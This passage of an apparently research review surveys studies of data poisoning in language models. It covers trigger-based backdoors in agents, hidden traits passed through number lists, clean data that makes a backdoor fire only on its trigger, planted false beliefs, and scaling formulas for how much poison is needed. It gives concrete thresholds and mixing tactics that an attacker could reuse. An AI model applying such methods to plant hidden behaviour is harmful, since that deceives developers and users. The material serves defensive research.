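Clean fine-tuning made the command backdoor stronger. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, success over 32 samples averaged 30.2% after pretraining, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. The average rose to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and stayed close to that after preference training (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). The pretrained model had not yet learned to act as an agent in the format used for testing, and fine-tuning taught it to. A developer who tested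 only the pretrained model could easily have missed the backdoor.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that fine-tuning had the opposite effect in a different situation, where a developer builds a software-engineering agent from someone else's model that already contains a backdoor. Before the developer's training, the backdoor had a 100% success rate, measured with one sample for each of 100 triggered prompts. After 3,000 updates on clean examples, the rate was 8% for a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% for a 7-billion one and 7% for a 30-billion one.

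The difference probably comes from how well each backdoor worked before fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues inserted a backdoor that already worked every time in the agent's own format, so fine-tuning could only weaken it. Hu and colleagues' models had learned a rule but couldn't yet apply it reliably.

Reinforcement learning made little difference in either case. In the experiments by Zhan and colleagues, success after this stage was 7%, 20% and 8%. When they placed the trigger as early as possible in the task, the largest model's rate went from 6% to 12%, but with 100 prompts this could be chance. The effect is probably small because reinforcement learning adjusts what a model does during its training tasks. If the trigger never appears in those tasks, the model does not issue the command and so is not penalised for it.

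### Results with fewer documents

Half a million documents is a lot for an attacker to place, but in an appendix Hu and colleagues also report runs with 250, 2,500 and 50,000 documents, all of which state the rule. To save compute, they trained the smaller models in these runs on smaller corpora, at roughly 20 to 25 tokens per parameter. Each figure below comes from a single training run. Success means that at least one of 32 samples contained the command after all post-training. A dash marks a combination with no reported run.

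| Model size | Corpus (tokens) | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | rare string | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | rare string | 0.0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | rare string | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
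| 4 billion | 100 billion | ordinary | 0.0% | – | – |

250 documents did not work at any size, and 2,500 had almost no effect. The 1.4% of prompts corresponds to 0.07% of single samples. The backdoor does seem to have caused these few cases, since the same model never issued the command on these tasks without the trigger, but an attacker could hardly rely on it.

These documents were also much shorter than the ones in the gibberish experiments. The reported counts and shares imply about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 for Souly and colleagues. At that length, 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens and 250 contain about 50,000, while the original 250 gibberish documents contained about 420,000. The command backdoor therefore needs more poison than gibberish, whether measured in documents or tokens.

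None of this rules out a constant count above 250. The zeros in the 250 column show only that 250 is too few at each of these sizes. The required count could be 100,000 at every size, or it could grow with the corpus.

The runs with 50,000 poisoned documents don't distinguish these possibilities. In these runs, the poison share falls from about 0.07% to 0.01% as the corpus and models grow. If the attack depended on the share, and model size made no difference, success should fall steadily. If it depended on the count, success should stay roughly level or rise with model size. The success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, which fit neither pattern.

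Chance could explain the difference between 0.6% and 20.8%, since each figure comes from a single run. At the full 0.1% share, three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the rare string ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, though they differed only in the random seed. The 20.8% is also odd because the same size of model averaged only 4.0% with ten times as many poisoned documents in a corpus two and a half times as large. Both the count and the share of poisoned documents were higher in that case, so neither theory predicts a weaker backdoor.

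The drop at the largest size may also look steeper than it is, because the researchers compared the 4-billion-parameter runs with the highest-scoring of their three runs at the full share. That run reached 20.0%, while the average of the three was 10.5%.

A more basic problem is that no two of these runs keep the model size and the number of documents the same while changing the corpus, so they can't isolate g, the exponent for corpus size in n* = c × D^g × N^(−b). Even g − b can't be estimated, because nobody has located the number of documents at which the backdoor starts to work reliably for any of the three models. Finding it would require testing several document counts between 2,500 and 500,000, repeated with different seeds on at least two corpus sizes.

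### The effect of model size

In their main runs, Hu and colleagues varied only the model, training all three on the same corpus with the same number of poisoned documents. Attack success rose strongly with model size, which suggests that b, the measure of how much less poison a bigger model needs, is positive for this behaviour. The researchers suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training.

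Experiments on fine-tuning cover a much wider range of model sizes. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) poisoned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 100 of them harmful. One dataset taught models to comply with harmful requests, another taught political bias, and a third taught a backdoor similar to the one in *Sleeper Agents*, in which the model writes insecure code when the prompt gives a later year.

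The researchers scored how much of the bad behaviour each model had learned, from 0 to 1, and related the score to the logarithm of the model's size. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more compliance (p = 0.001) and bias (p = 0.022). Assuming natural logarithms, a model ten times as large scored about 0.15 higher on compliance. For the code backdoor, the closest of the three to an agent attack, the estimated effect was about 0.06 and not statistically significant (p = 0.129).

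In the Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger models appeared less susceptible. Without Gemma 2, the code backdoor trend becomes significant in most of the analyses, but this is weak support because the family was excluded after its results were seen. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the small Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the large one unusually robust. They also note that larger models might lose their safety training more easily, which would explain the compliance results even if larger models don't generally learn more from poisoned data.

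Other studies mostly agree that larger models are more vulnerable. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), 100 poisoned examples caused more than twice as many misclassifications in a 3-billion-parameter model as in one with 770 million. But Bowen and colleagues point out that in another experiment from the same paper, the largest model (11 billion parameters) was the least affected. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that average attack success on code models rose from 78.6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.2% at 14 billion. Of the four behaviours that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining, only prompt repetition clearly got worse with model size.

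Model size seems to matter most for behaviours that are difficult for small models. Almost any model can produce gibberish, and the number of documents needed for that backdoor barely depends on model size. Issuing an exact command in an unfamiliar setting is harder, and Hu and colleagues found the steepest trend for that behaviour. This is only a guess from a handful of attacks, but it would explain why b looks close to zero in one experiment and large in another.

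Larger models don't always keep more of what they learned. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a competitor in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After the same supervised fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while those with 709 million parameters or more kept under 15%. This is the reverse of what *Sleeper Agents* found, though the planted preference had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning may have affected it more directly than it would affect a hidden backdoor.

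### Would a frontier model be more vulnerable?

Hu and colleagues expect frontier models, which are orders of magnitude larger than theirs, to be at least as vulnerable, though they say that confirming this would take far more computing power than they had. Their expectation is plausible for a fixed poison share, because the trend shows no sign of levelling off in their single-sample figures and most of the fine-tuning evidence shows the same trend in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

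However, 0.1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be about 75 million documents of the length used in these experiments. An attacker who could place only the original half a million would have a share of 0.0007%. Whether that is enough depends on g and on how far any added vulnerability in the larger model offsets the dilution. These experiments measure neither. They give some reason to think that a frontier model would be more vulnerable to the same share of poison, but very little evidence about its vulnerability to the same number of poisoned documents.

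Post-training at frontier companies is also a much harder test. The entire reinforcement learning stage here took eight or nine hours on four GPUs. Many developers now add a phase focused on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues don't know how a backdoor would fare in it. Longer training could weaken the backdoor, as fine-tuning did for Zhan and colleagues, or it could make the agent better at carrying out the planted command.

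The behaviour was also simple in that the command was always the same string. A backdoored coding agent that slipped a different subtle flaw into each project would be more worrying, but nobody has shown that pretraining poison can plant behaviour like that and have it survive later training. What such an agent could do would also depend on its permissions. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses, an agent without write access can't delete protected data, however it was trained.

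Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors at several rates in their own large pretraining runs and check which of them still work after post-training. If a developer planted the same number of documents in the training data of two successive models, the second trained on a larger corpus, the comparison would show whether that number is still as effective at full scale.

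## When adding clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning strengthened the command backdoor of Hu and colleagues, probably because it taught the model to act as an agent. *Homeopathic Learning* describes a set of poisoned examples that does almost nothing on its own but starts to work once clean examples of the same kind are mixed in. This is unusual, since extra clean data has little effect on simple backdoors. In a summary of the work, *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) say they showed the effect in small models fine-tuned on datasets they constructed. Still, it means that the effect of clean data depends on what the data contains as well as how much there is.

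### Number lists that teach a model German

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output that is unrelated to the trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on number lists written by a copy of it that was told to love owls. The fine-tuned model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. This works only if the two models have the same base model or closely matched ones.

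In *Homeopathic Learning*, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for users with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. They kept only well-formed lists of integers, so the training data contained no German. The same model produced the clean examples by continuing lists without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B on the lists and asked it everyday questions. All the rates below are percentages of individual responses, with each attempt counted separately.

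After training on 5,000 poisoned lists alone, the model never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, it answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned the trigger name and never when it mentioned another name. Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model from Google, went from 0% to 98.7% in a similar test.

The longer training that comes with more data doesn't explain the result. The 5,000 poisoned lists alone still produced no German when the model trained on them for as many steps as on the full mixture, and even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German. The trigger was also necessary. When the researchers deleted the names from all the examples, the German disappeared in all nine settings, including some that had exceeded 90%.

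They also held the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poison share. The model gave no German answers at 0% or 100% poison, and the most (58.7%) at 30%. A second set of runs showed the rise and fall again but reached only 36.7% at 30% poison, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

### The effect without subliminal learning

*Homeopathic Learning* reports that the pattern seen with hidden signals in number lists also appears in three settings where no teacher model passes on a trait.

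| Planted behaviour | Training examples without clean data | Training examples with clean data | Rate without clean data | Rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers | 5,000 poisoned | 5,000 poisoned, 100,000 clean | 0% | 72.0% |
| 19th-century persona | 600 poisoned | 600 poisoned, 20,000 clean | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers | 970 poisoned | 194 poisoned, 776 clean | 6.7% | 15.7% |
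| Misread digits | 500 poisoned | 500 poisoned, 9,000 clean | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The model learns the persona from bird names. In the poisoned examples, a user with the trigger name asks for a bird species and gets an outdated name from an 1838 book. In the clean examples, other users get names from the same book that are still in use. With enough clean examples, the model answers the trigger user's general questions as if it lived in the 19th century. The 71.9% is probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A manual check of 220 answers that the judge had counted in related runs with Gemma found a coherent persona in only 55.5%. Most of the others contained old-fashioned fragments, though these too appeared only with the trigger name.

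The misalignment experiment is closer to something developers might do. In inoculation prompting, a developer trains a model on examples of unwanted behaviour but adds a prompt that asks for that behaviour, hoping the model won't behave that way without the prompt. The experiment's poisoned examples used such a prompt, followed by answers that gamed a stated scoring rule. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under an ordinary prompt.

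The total stayed at 970 examples, so the mixture contained a fifth as many poisoned examples as the fully poisoned set. Training on it still produced more than twice as many misaligned answers to unrelated questions under the inoculation prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate was 4.5%, about the same as before training. The increase is modest, and the researchers reported the worst of five checkpoints for each run, which slightly inflates the rates. A model trained only on clean examples scored 5.4% on this measure.

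The digit classifier is a small network that reads handwritten numerals. The researchers added a white patch to images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The clean data were correctly labelled images of the same digits without the patch. The researchers then tested whether the patch also made the network misread 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had not poisoned. Every training set included 2,000 correctly labelled images of these other digits.

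As in the misalignment experiment, every run took the same number of training steps, so longer training can't explain the result. With 9,000 clean images added, the network trained on each poisoned image about 8 times instead of 38, yet the backdoor spread to six times as many of the other digits. Without clean data, the poison worked on the digits 0 to 4, but the network also classified 83.5% of the images without a patch as 7. Adding clean images confined the error to images with the patch.

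Clean data doesn't always create a backdoor, even with a clear trigger. A dataset of risky financial advice made the model misaligned with or without clean data, but adding clean data changed when the misalignment appeared. After training on 1,500 poisoned examples and 30,000 general instructions, the model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it did so about as rarely as the original model. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts might conclude that the clean data had fixed the problem.

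### Which clean data works, and how much poison it takes

Clean data has to resemble the poison to strengthen the backdoor. In the German experiment, *Homeopathic Learning* reports a rate of 0% when general instructions replaced all the clean number lists. General instructions had no effect in the bird-name experiment either. When they replaced only half of the clean lists, the German rate fell from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers. So unrelated data weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, as long as some contrasting examples remain.

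The misalignment experiment is a partial exception. The share of misaligned answers was 6.7% with poison alone, 9.7% with general instructions added as clean data, 15.7% with closely matched clean data, and 6.0% with school mathematics problems. General instructions may have overlapped more with the poisoned tasks in this experiment because those tasks included everyday requests such as writing a poem.

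The attack also needs enough poisoned data. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B gave German answers 0% of the time after training on 400 poisoned lists, 18% after 500, and 70% after 1,500. Gemma needed a few thousand poisoned lists. The threshold of about 500 is for Qwen3-8B with a batch size of 128. With batches of 64 or fewer examples, 500 poisoned lists no longer worked, even though the model trained for more steps.

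A likely reason is that most of the smaller batches contained no poisoned list. Adding too much clean data also leaves most batches without one. With 500 poisoned lists, two runs with 25,000 clean lists peaked at 10% and 24%, while two runs with 200,000 peaked at 0% and 2%. With 200,000 clean lists, only about one batch in three contained a poisoned list.

But this isn't a strict rule. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the peak rates stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 lists, where there was an average of one poisoned list in every two batches. In the bird-name experiment, 2% poison was enough in batches of 16, or about one poisoned example in every three batches. The bird-name examples show old-fashioned names openly, which may be easier to learn from than a faint pattern in numbers.

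No single value of g in n* = c × D^g describes this attack, because the effect of adding clean lists depends on how many poisoned lists there are. With 5,000 poisoned lists, adding clean ones helps the attacker, which corresponds to a negative g. With 1,500, it makes little difference over the range tested, and with 500, it eventually hurts the attacker.

### Why contrast helps

In the poisoned data, the task (lists of numbers) and the trigger (the user's name) always occur together, so a model trained only on these examples could associate German with either one. Adding clean lists ties German to the name, because these lists contain the task without the name and come from a model that had no instruction to use German.

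*Homeopathic Learning* expresses this as a ridge regression, a standard method that fits weights to data while penalising large ones. Here is a small version with two features. Every example has the task feature, and only poisoned examples have the trigger. The target is 1 for poisoned examples and 0 for clean ones. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the regression chooses the two weights that minimise

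n_p (1 − w_task − w_trigger)² + n_c w_task² + 1 × w_task² + 100 × w_trigger²

The first two terms are the errors on poisoned and clean examples, and the last two are the penalties. The values 1 and 100 are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. The paper assumes that the trigger has a much larger penalty because a network represents the whole task more strongly than a single name, so it takes a smaller change to attach a behaviour to the task.

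Setting the derivatives to zero gives

w_trigger = 1 / (1 + 100/n_p + 100/(1 + n_c))

and the ratio of the trigger's weight to the task's weight is (1 + n_c)/100.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Weight on the task | Weight on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 500 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 50 | unlimited | 0 | 0.33 |

Without clean data, nearly all the weight goes to the task because its penalty is lower. That fits the training data well but doesn't help the attacker. An ordinary conversation contains the trigger name but no list of numbers, so only the trigger's weight of 0.01 matters there.

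Each clean example then has the same effect as raising the penalty on the task's weight by 1. After 10,000 of them, the effective penalty on the task is 10,001, compared with 100 on the trigger, so the weight moves to the trigger. The last row of the table shows why there is a minimum poison count. Unlimited clean data removes the task as an explanation, but 50 poisoned examples are too few to overcome the trigger's penalty. Unrelated clean data has no task feature, so it changes neither weight.

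Measurements inside the models partly support this account. The researchers measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model's internal state in the direction that a German instruction produces. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved it slightly on all prompts, by 100 units with the trigger name and 51 with other names. Training on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists moved it by 600 units with the trigger name and only about 30 with other names.

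But the regression leaves a lot out. It predicts that no amount of poison works without clean data, yet 200,000 poisoned lists alone made Gemma answer the trigger user in German every time. It also has no batches, so it can't explain why too much clean data eventually weakens the effect. The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the model's parameters, matters too. With plain gradient descent instead of the usual adaptive method, Gemma never learned the German backdoor.

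### What this implies for pretraining

Nobody has shown this effect in pretraining. Qwen3-8B reached 84% in a single pass over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists, so the model doesn't need to see any example twice. That makes the effect slightly more plausible in pretraining, where models often see a document only once or a few times.

Other differences count against it. Nearly all the language-model experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to LoRA. When *Homeopathic Learning* instead updated all of Gemma's parameters, as pretraining does, all nine runs learned the German backdoor, but six later lost it completely. The number-list attack would also be hard to carry out, because an outsider can't generate lists from a matching copy of a model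 that doesn't exist yet. The bird-name attack doesn't have that problem.

Even if the effect occurs in pretraining, larger corpora wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous. A web corpus already contains a huge amount of text without the trigger, and in the regression, adding more clean examples soon makes little difference. With 500 poisoned examples, going from 10,000 clean examples to an unlimited number raises the trigger's weight only from 0.826 to 0.833. Corpus growth might matter more for poison in an obscure format, because a small corpus could lack clean text in that format while a larger one might include some. This is speculation that no experiment has tested.

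The same reasoning may explain why Souly and colleagues saw so little change when they added clean data. Their fine-tuning sets included refusals without the trigger from the start, which supplied the contrast, and the larger sets added only unrelated instructions. Their pretraining attacks also worked with 250 documents, far fewer than one per batch, so a backdoor doesn't always need roughly one poisoned example per batch. If it did, poisoning Pythia's full training run of 143,000 batches would take about 143,000 poisoned sequences, and at a fixed batch size the requirement would grow in proportion to the corpus.

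Post-training is a more immediate concern, because developers often combine data from several sources that use similar tasks and formats. *Homeopathic Learning* gives the example of training one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If one specialised model has an unwanted trait, its subject area could act as the trigger, and the outputs of the others would supply the contrast. An audit that tested each source separately could miss the problem. The paper suggests removing templates and tags that identify a source before mixing the data, so that a trait has fewer features to become linked to, but it doesn't test whether this works. Removing the distinguishing feature would be harder when that feature is the subject itself.

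## False beliefs and general damage

Extra clean text does little to weaken a simple backdoor, because it almost never contains the trigger. It should work better against poison that has no trigger, since other text about a car maker can counteract a false claim about that company, and the whole corpus can counteract random junk. Extra clean text does work better against general damage, but its effect on false beliefs depends on how much of it is about the same subject.

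### Preferences between companies

Graf and colleagues planted preferences in pretraining corpora of 2.6 to 52 billion tokens, or about 40 tokens per model parameter. For each of three pairs of competitors (Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote 60 short texts favouring one company for reasons such as safety or cost. They mixed 40 of these texts into the pretraining data, repeating them many times, and kept the other 20 for testing. They checked whether a model assigned higher probability to the test texts than to the same texts with the company names swapped.

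Clean models preferred the chosen company 52 to 55% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added at each poison share, before and after supervised fine-tuning on clean data.

| Model size | Base, 0.001% | Base, 0.01% | Base, 0.1% | Fine-tuned, 0.001% | Fine-tuned, 0.01% | Fine-tuned, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
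| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

At a poison share of 0.1%, the base models shifted by about 20 points at every size. That is probably a ceiling, since the larger models shifted almost as far with a tenth of the poison, so the equal shifts are weak evidence that the share alone determines the effect. At 0.001%, below the apparent ceiling, the effect nearly quadrupled from the smallest model to the largest.

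The poison count fits these results better. Several runs had similar numbers of poisoned tokens in corpora of very different sizes.

| Poisoned tokens | Effect in the smaller corpus | Effect in the larger corpus |
|---|---|---|
| 260,000 to 284,000 | 9.5 (65 million parameters) | 11.1 (709 million) |
| 520,000 to 600,000 | 16.0 (150 million) | 11.2 (1.3 billion) |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 18.6 (65 million) | 17.6 (709 million) |
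| 5.2 to 6.0 million | 20.1 (150 million) | 18.7 (1.3 billion) |

The larger corpus in each row is 9 to 11 times the size of the smaller one, but the effects are within two points of each other in three of the four rows. The 520,000-to-600,000 row does suggest some dilution. The planted texts are about 50 tokens long, so 260,000 tokens is roughly 5,000 texts. As in the gibberish experiments, the models grew with the corpora, so the results are evidence only about g − b and can't separate dilution from the effect of model size.

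The choice of claims may also explain why clean text did so little to dilute the poison. The clean models were close to 50%, so ordinary web text apparently doesn't much favour either company in such sentences, and the poison had no established belief to overturn. A claim that the corpus contradicts would be a better test of dilution.

Larger models kept less of the effect after fine-tuning. In the largest model, a hundredfold increase in poison raised the remaining effect only from 2.3 to 2.6 points. Each score rests on only 60 test texts, so differences of a point or two mean little. Some of the drop after fine-tuning may come from the testing format, because the researchers tested base models in the format of the poison and fine-tuned models in a chat format. When they removed conversational labels such as "User" from the poison, the two largest models kept essentially none of the effect.

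This is fairly reassuring, but it conflicts with the earlier belief experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which Graf and colleagues adapted. In that experiment, planted preferences survived post-training. The models were trained on about 100 million poisoned tokens, roughly twice the largest amount Graf and colleagues used.

### Competition from true documents

Medical misinformation is a harder case for an attacker because the corpus already contains a lot of accurate medical text. In 2025, Alber and colleagues planted false medical articles in The Pile, a public training dataset that includes papers from the PubMed database. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%, or 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each) with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. So abundant accurate text doesn't prevent the harm,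 though it may keep it small. Because this result comes from a single corpus size, we can't tell from it whether the effect depends on the number of false articles or on their share of the corpus.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied the competition directly, with small models trained from scratch on mathematical problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the correct solution's share of the probability,

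share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(false))

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced. A model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores 50%.

An 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when every error followed one consistent false rule. Differences in length caused most of the shortfall from 50%. Models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave similar results, at 54.5 to 56.8% for random errors and 49.3 to 50.7% for the consistent rule. Training therefore gave correct solutions a modest advantage over random errors but none over a consistent false rule. The one exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

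With consistent errors, the outcome depended on how common they were relative to correct solutions. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the model gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. These percentages count even slight differences in probability, so they exaggerate how strongly the model favored one solution over the other.

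This suggests a different share from the one that poisoning papers usually report. What matters is false text as a fraction of the text on the same subject. If true and false documents are equally convincing, the false claim becomes the more probable one once there are about as many false documents as true ones:

n* = T

where T is the number of true documents on the subject. Smaller numbers still have an effect, since a model that reproduces training frequencies will sometimes give the false answer. If T grows with the corpus as D^s, the exponent g in n* = c × D^g equals s. For a subject whose coverage keeps pace with the corpus, s is 1 and the attacker needs a constant share. For a subject that has 200 pages on the whole web, all of them already in the corpus, s is 0 and the attacker needs about 200 documents however much other text the developer adds.

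The formula is only a rough guide, because real documents differ in quality and developers repeat some of them. False documents may also share features that help a model to discount them. In a set of labelled news articles, *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) found that two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. A model that has seen one false statement in a document could therefore predict the next statement better by tracking whether the document is reliable. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article is honest. And an attacker can write pages that are accurate except for the planted claim.

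### False statements late in training

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on text that gave some countries the wrong capital. The original training data contradicts these claims many times over, but after 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of direct tests.

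In pretraining, 1,000 documents might not be enough, because the false statements here came after the true ones and in a concentrated block, which an attacker on the open web can't normally arrange. The change was also shallower than it appeared in the direct tests. Tian and Rizoiu had the models play a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed rule then used the answers to pick one of eight cities. It picked the false capital only 2.7 to 21.3% of the time, compared with 0.3 to 6.9% for models trained on true statements. In most models, accuracy fell by more than false-capital picks rose, because partly changed answers often pointed to a third city. For Gemma 2 9B, accuracy dropped from 88.1% to 61.7%.

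In the same experiments, true statements about the affected countries suppressed the false answers, but unrelated text gave no protection, as with backdoors. When the researchers continued training one poisoned model on text that left out those countries, its false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

Correcting the model with true statements didn't always undo the damage. In one version of the experiment, false statements had replaced the true ones in the poisoned data. After correction, the model chose the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below chance. A clean model that received the same correction scored 88.4% in the game. In another version, the false statements appeared alongside the true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web. That model's accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% before correction to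 82.7% after it. Each correction result comes from a few runs, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

Dilution can also remove a detail from a story and leave the rest intact. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. After training on 100 short passages, which made up 1.76% of the continued training data, the model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts.

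Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a search for the planted figure would have missed more than half of them. In a further test, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages said "arrests for arson", 58.3% of answers made false assertions if the passages gave the correct number, and 66.7% did if they gave the inflated one. When the passages referred to charges instead, no answers made false assertions with either number. An experiment that tracks only the exact planted figure could therefore overstate how well clean data dilutes a false belief.

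### Damage to the model as a whole

General damage is a better candidate for dilution. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* reports experiments with models of 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters. The researchers inserted conversations in which a fixed trigger led to random characters or to French text, but they measured perplexity on clean text that didn't include the poison. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design at the same point in training. The relative rise in perplexity approximately followed

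Δ = C × ε^a

where ε is the poison share, C sets the overall size of the damage and a says how fast the damage changes with the share. The fitted values of a were not whole numbers, which is surprising because a simple argument predicts a = 2.

The argument works even for a model with a single parameter θ. Suppose the clean examples average 0, every poisoned example is 10, and training minimises the average squared error. Leaving out a constant, the quantity to minimise is

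(1 − ε) θ² + ε (θ − 10)²

which gives θ = 10ε. The error on clean data then rises by θ² = 100ε², so halving the poison share cuts the damage to a quarter. The same reasoning applies to any model whose loss is smooth and has a proper minimum on clean data. A small amount of poison moves the parameters in proportion to ε. At the minimum the loss is flat, so a small move raises it only by the square of the distance.

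Heavy-tailed data can change this. In such data, rare and extreme examples carry much of what there is to learn. The paper analyses a simplified regression that limits the influence of any single example to a cutoff τ. A low cutoff discards information from rare clean examples, while a high one gives each poisoned example more influence. With plenty of data, the extra error is proportional to

(A τ^(−(q − 1)) + B ε τ)²

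where A and B are constants and a smaller q means a heavier tail. The best cutoff is proportional to ε^(−1/q), and putting it back into the expression gives

a = 2 − 2/q

So a is 1 when q = 2 and 1.5 when q = 4, and it approaches 2 as the tail gets lighter.

Nobody sets such a cutoff when training a language model. The researchers argue that limited training time has a similar effect, because training adjusts some combinations of parameters quickly and others very slowly. Measurements on a model with 168 million parameters showed the heavy tail that this explanation requires. But the explanation relies on several assumptions that the researchers say haven't been tested, so the power law is better supported than the explanation for it.

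The value of a strongly affects how quickly the harm from a fixed number of poisoned documents shrinks as the corpus grows. Suppose a 1% share raises perplexity by 2%, and the corpus then grows a hundredfold with no new poison, so the share falls to 0.01%. The rise in perplexity falls to 0.2% if a = 0.5 and to 0.002% if a = 1.5. To keep the rise at 2%, an attacker would have to hold the share at 1%, which takes a hundred times as many documents whatever the value of a, so g = 1 in the formula for the count needed.

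This calculation assumes that *C* and *a* stay the same as training grows, but in the experiments both drifted during training, and at the end of the planned training both were higher in larger models. The paper's theory predicts that *a* starts near 1, then falls towards 0 in small models and rises in large ones. When *a* is near 0, a smaller share would barely reduce the damage, so dilution might fail for a small model trained for a very long time.

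Large models have a higher C, the value that the fitted line would reach at a poison share of 100%, but the law can still predict less damage for them at small shares. If C doubles while a rises from 1.0 to 1.2, the predicted damage at a share of 0.1% halves. The researchers warn that the law may not hold at very small shares, where most realistic attacks would fall. The fit therefore supports dilution over the range tested, but extrapolating it to a few hundred documents in trillions of tokens is guesswork.

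Planted falsehoods seem to do little general damage. Tian and Rizoiu tested one model on MMLU, a broad exam of 14,042 questions, after training it on false capitals. Its accuracy was 4.39 percentage points below the original model's, but only 0.31 points below that of a model trained on true capitals in the same way. Nearly all the loss therefore came from the additional training. A developer who relied on overall benchmark scores to detect false beliefs would probably miss them.

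### Subjects with few documents

An average over all text can improve while a small part of the model's knowledge stays badly wrong. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* shows a version of this problem in a simplified regression. If the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data, only a few clean examples affect each parameter, so a single poisoned example can shift it a long way. Lowering the poisoned share then reduces how many parameters the poison affects, but not how far each of those moves. The exponent becomes q/(q + 2), or 0.5 at q = 2, compared with 1 when every parameter has plenty of data.

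Something similar probably happens with obscure subjects, though regression parameters are only a loose analogy for them. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens has far more pages about vaccines than one of 150 billion, but it may have few or no additional pages about a small company or a local official. In the extreme case, an attacker writes about a new product or event before anyone else does. T is then close to zero, and the attacker needs only enough documents for the model to learn the claim at all.

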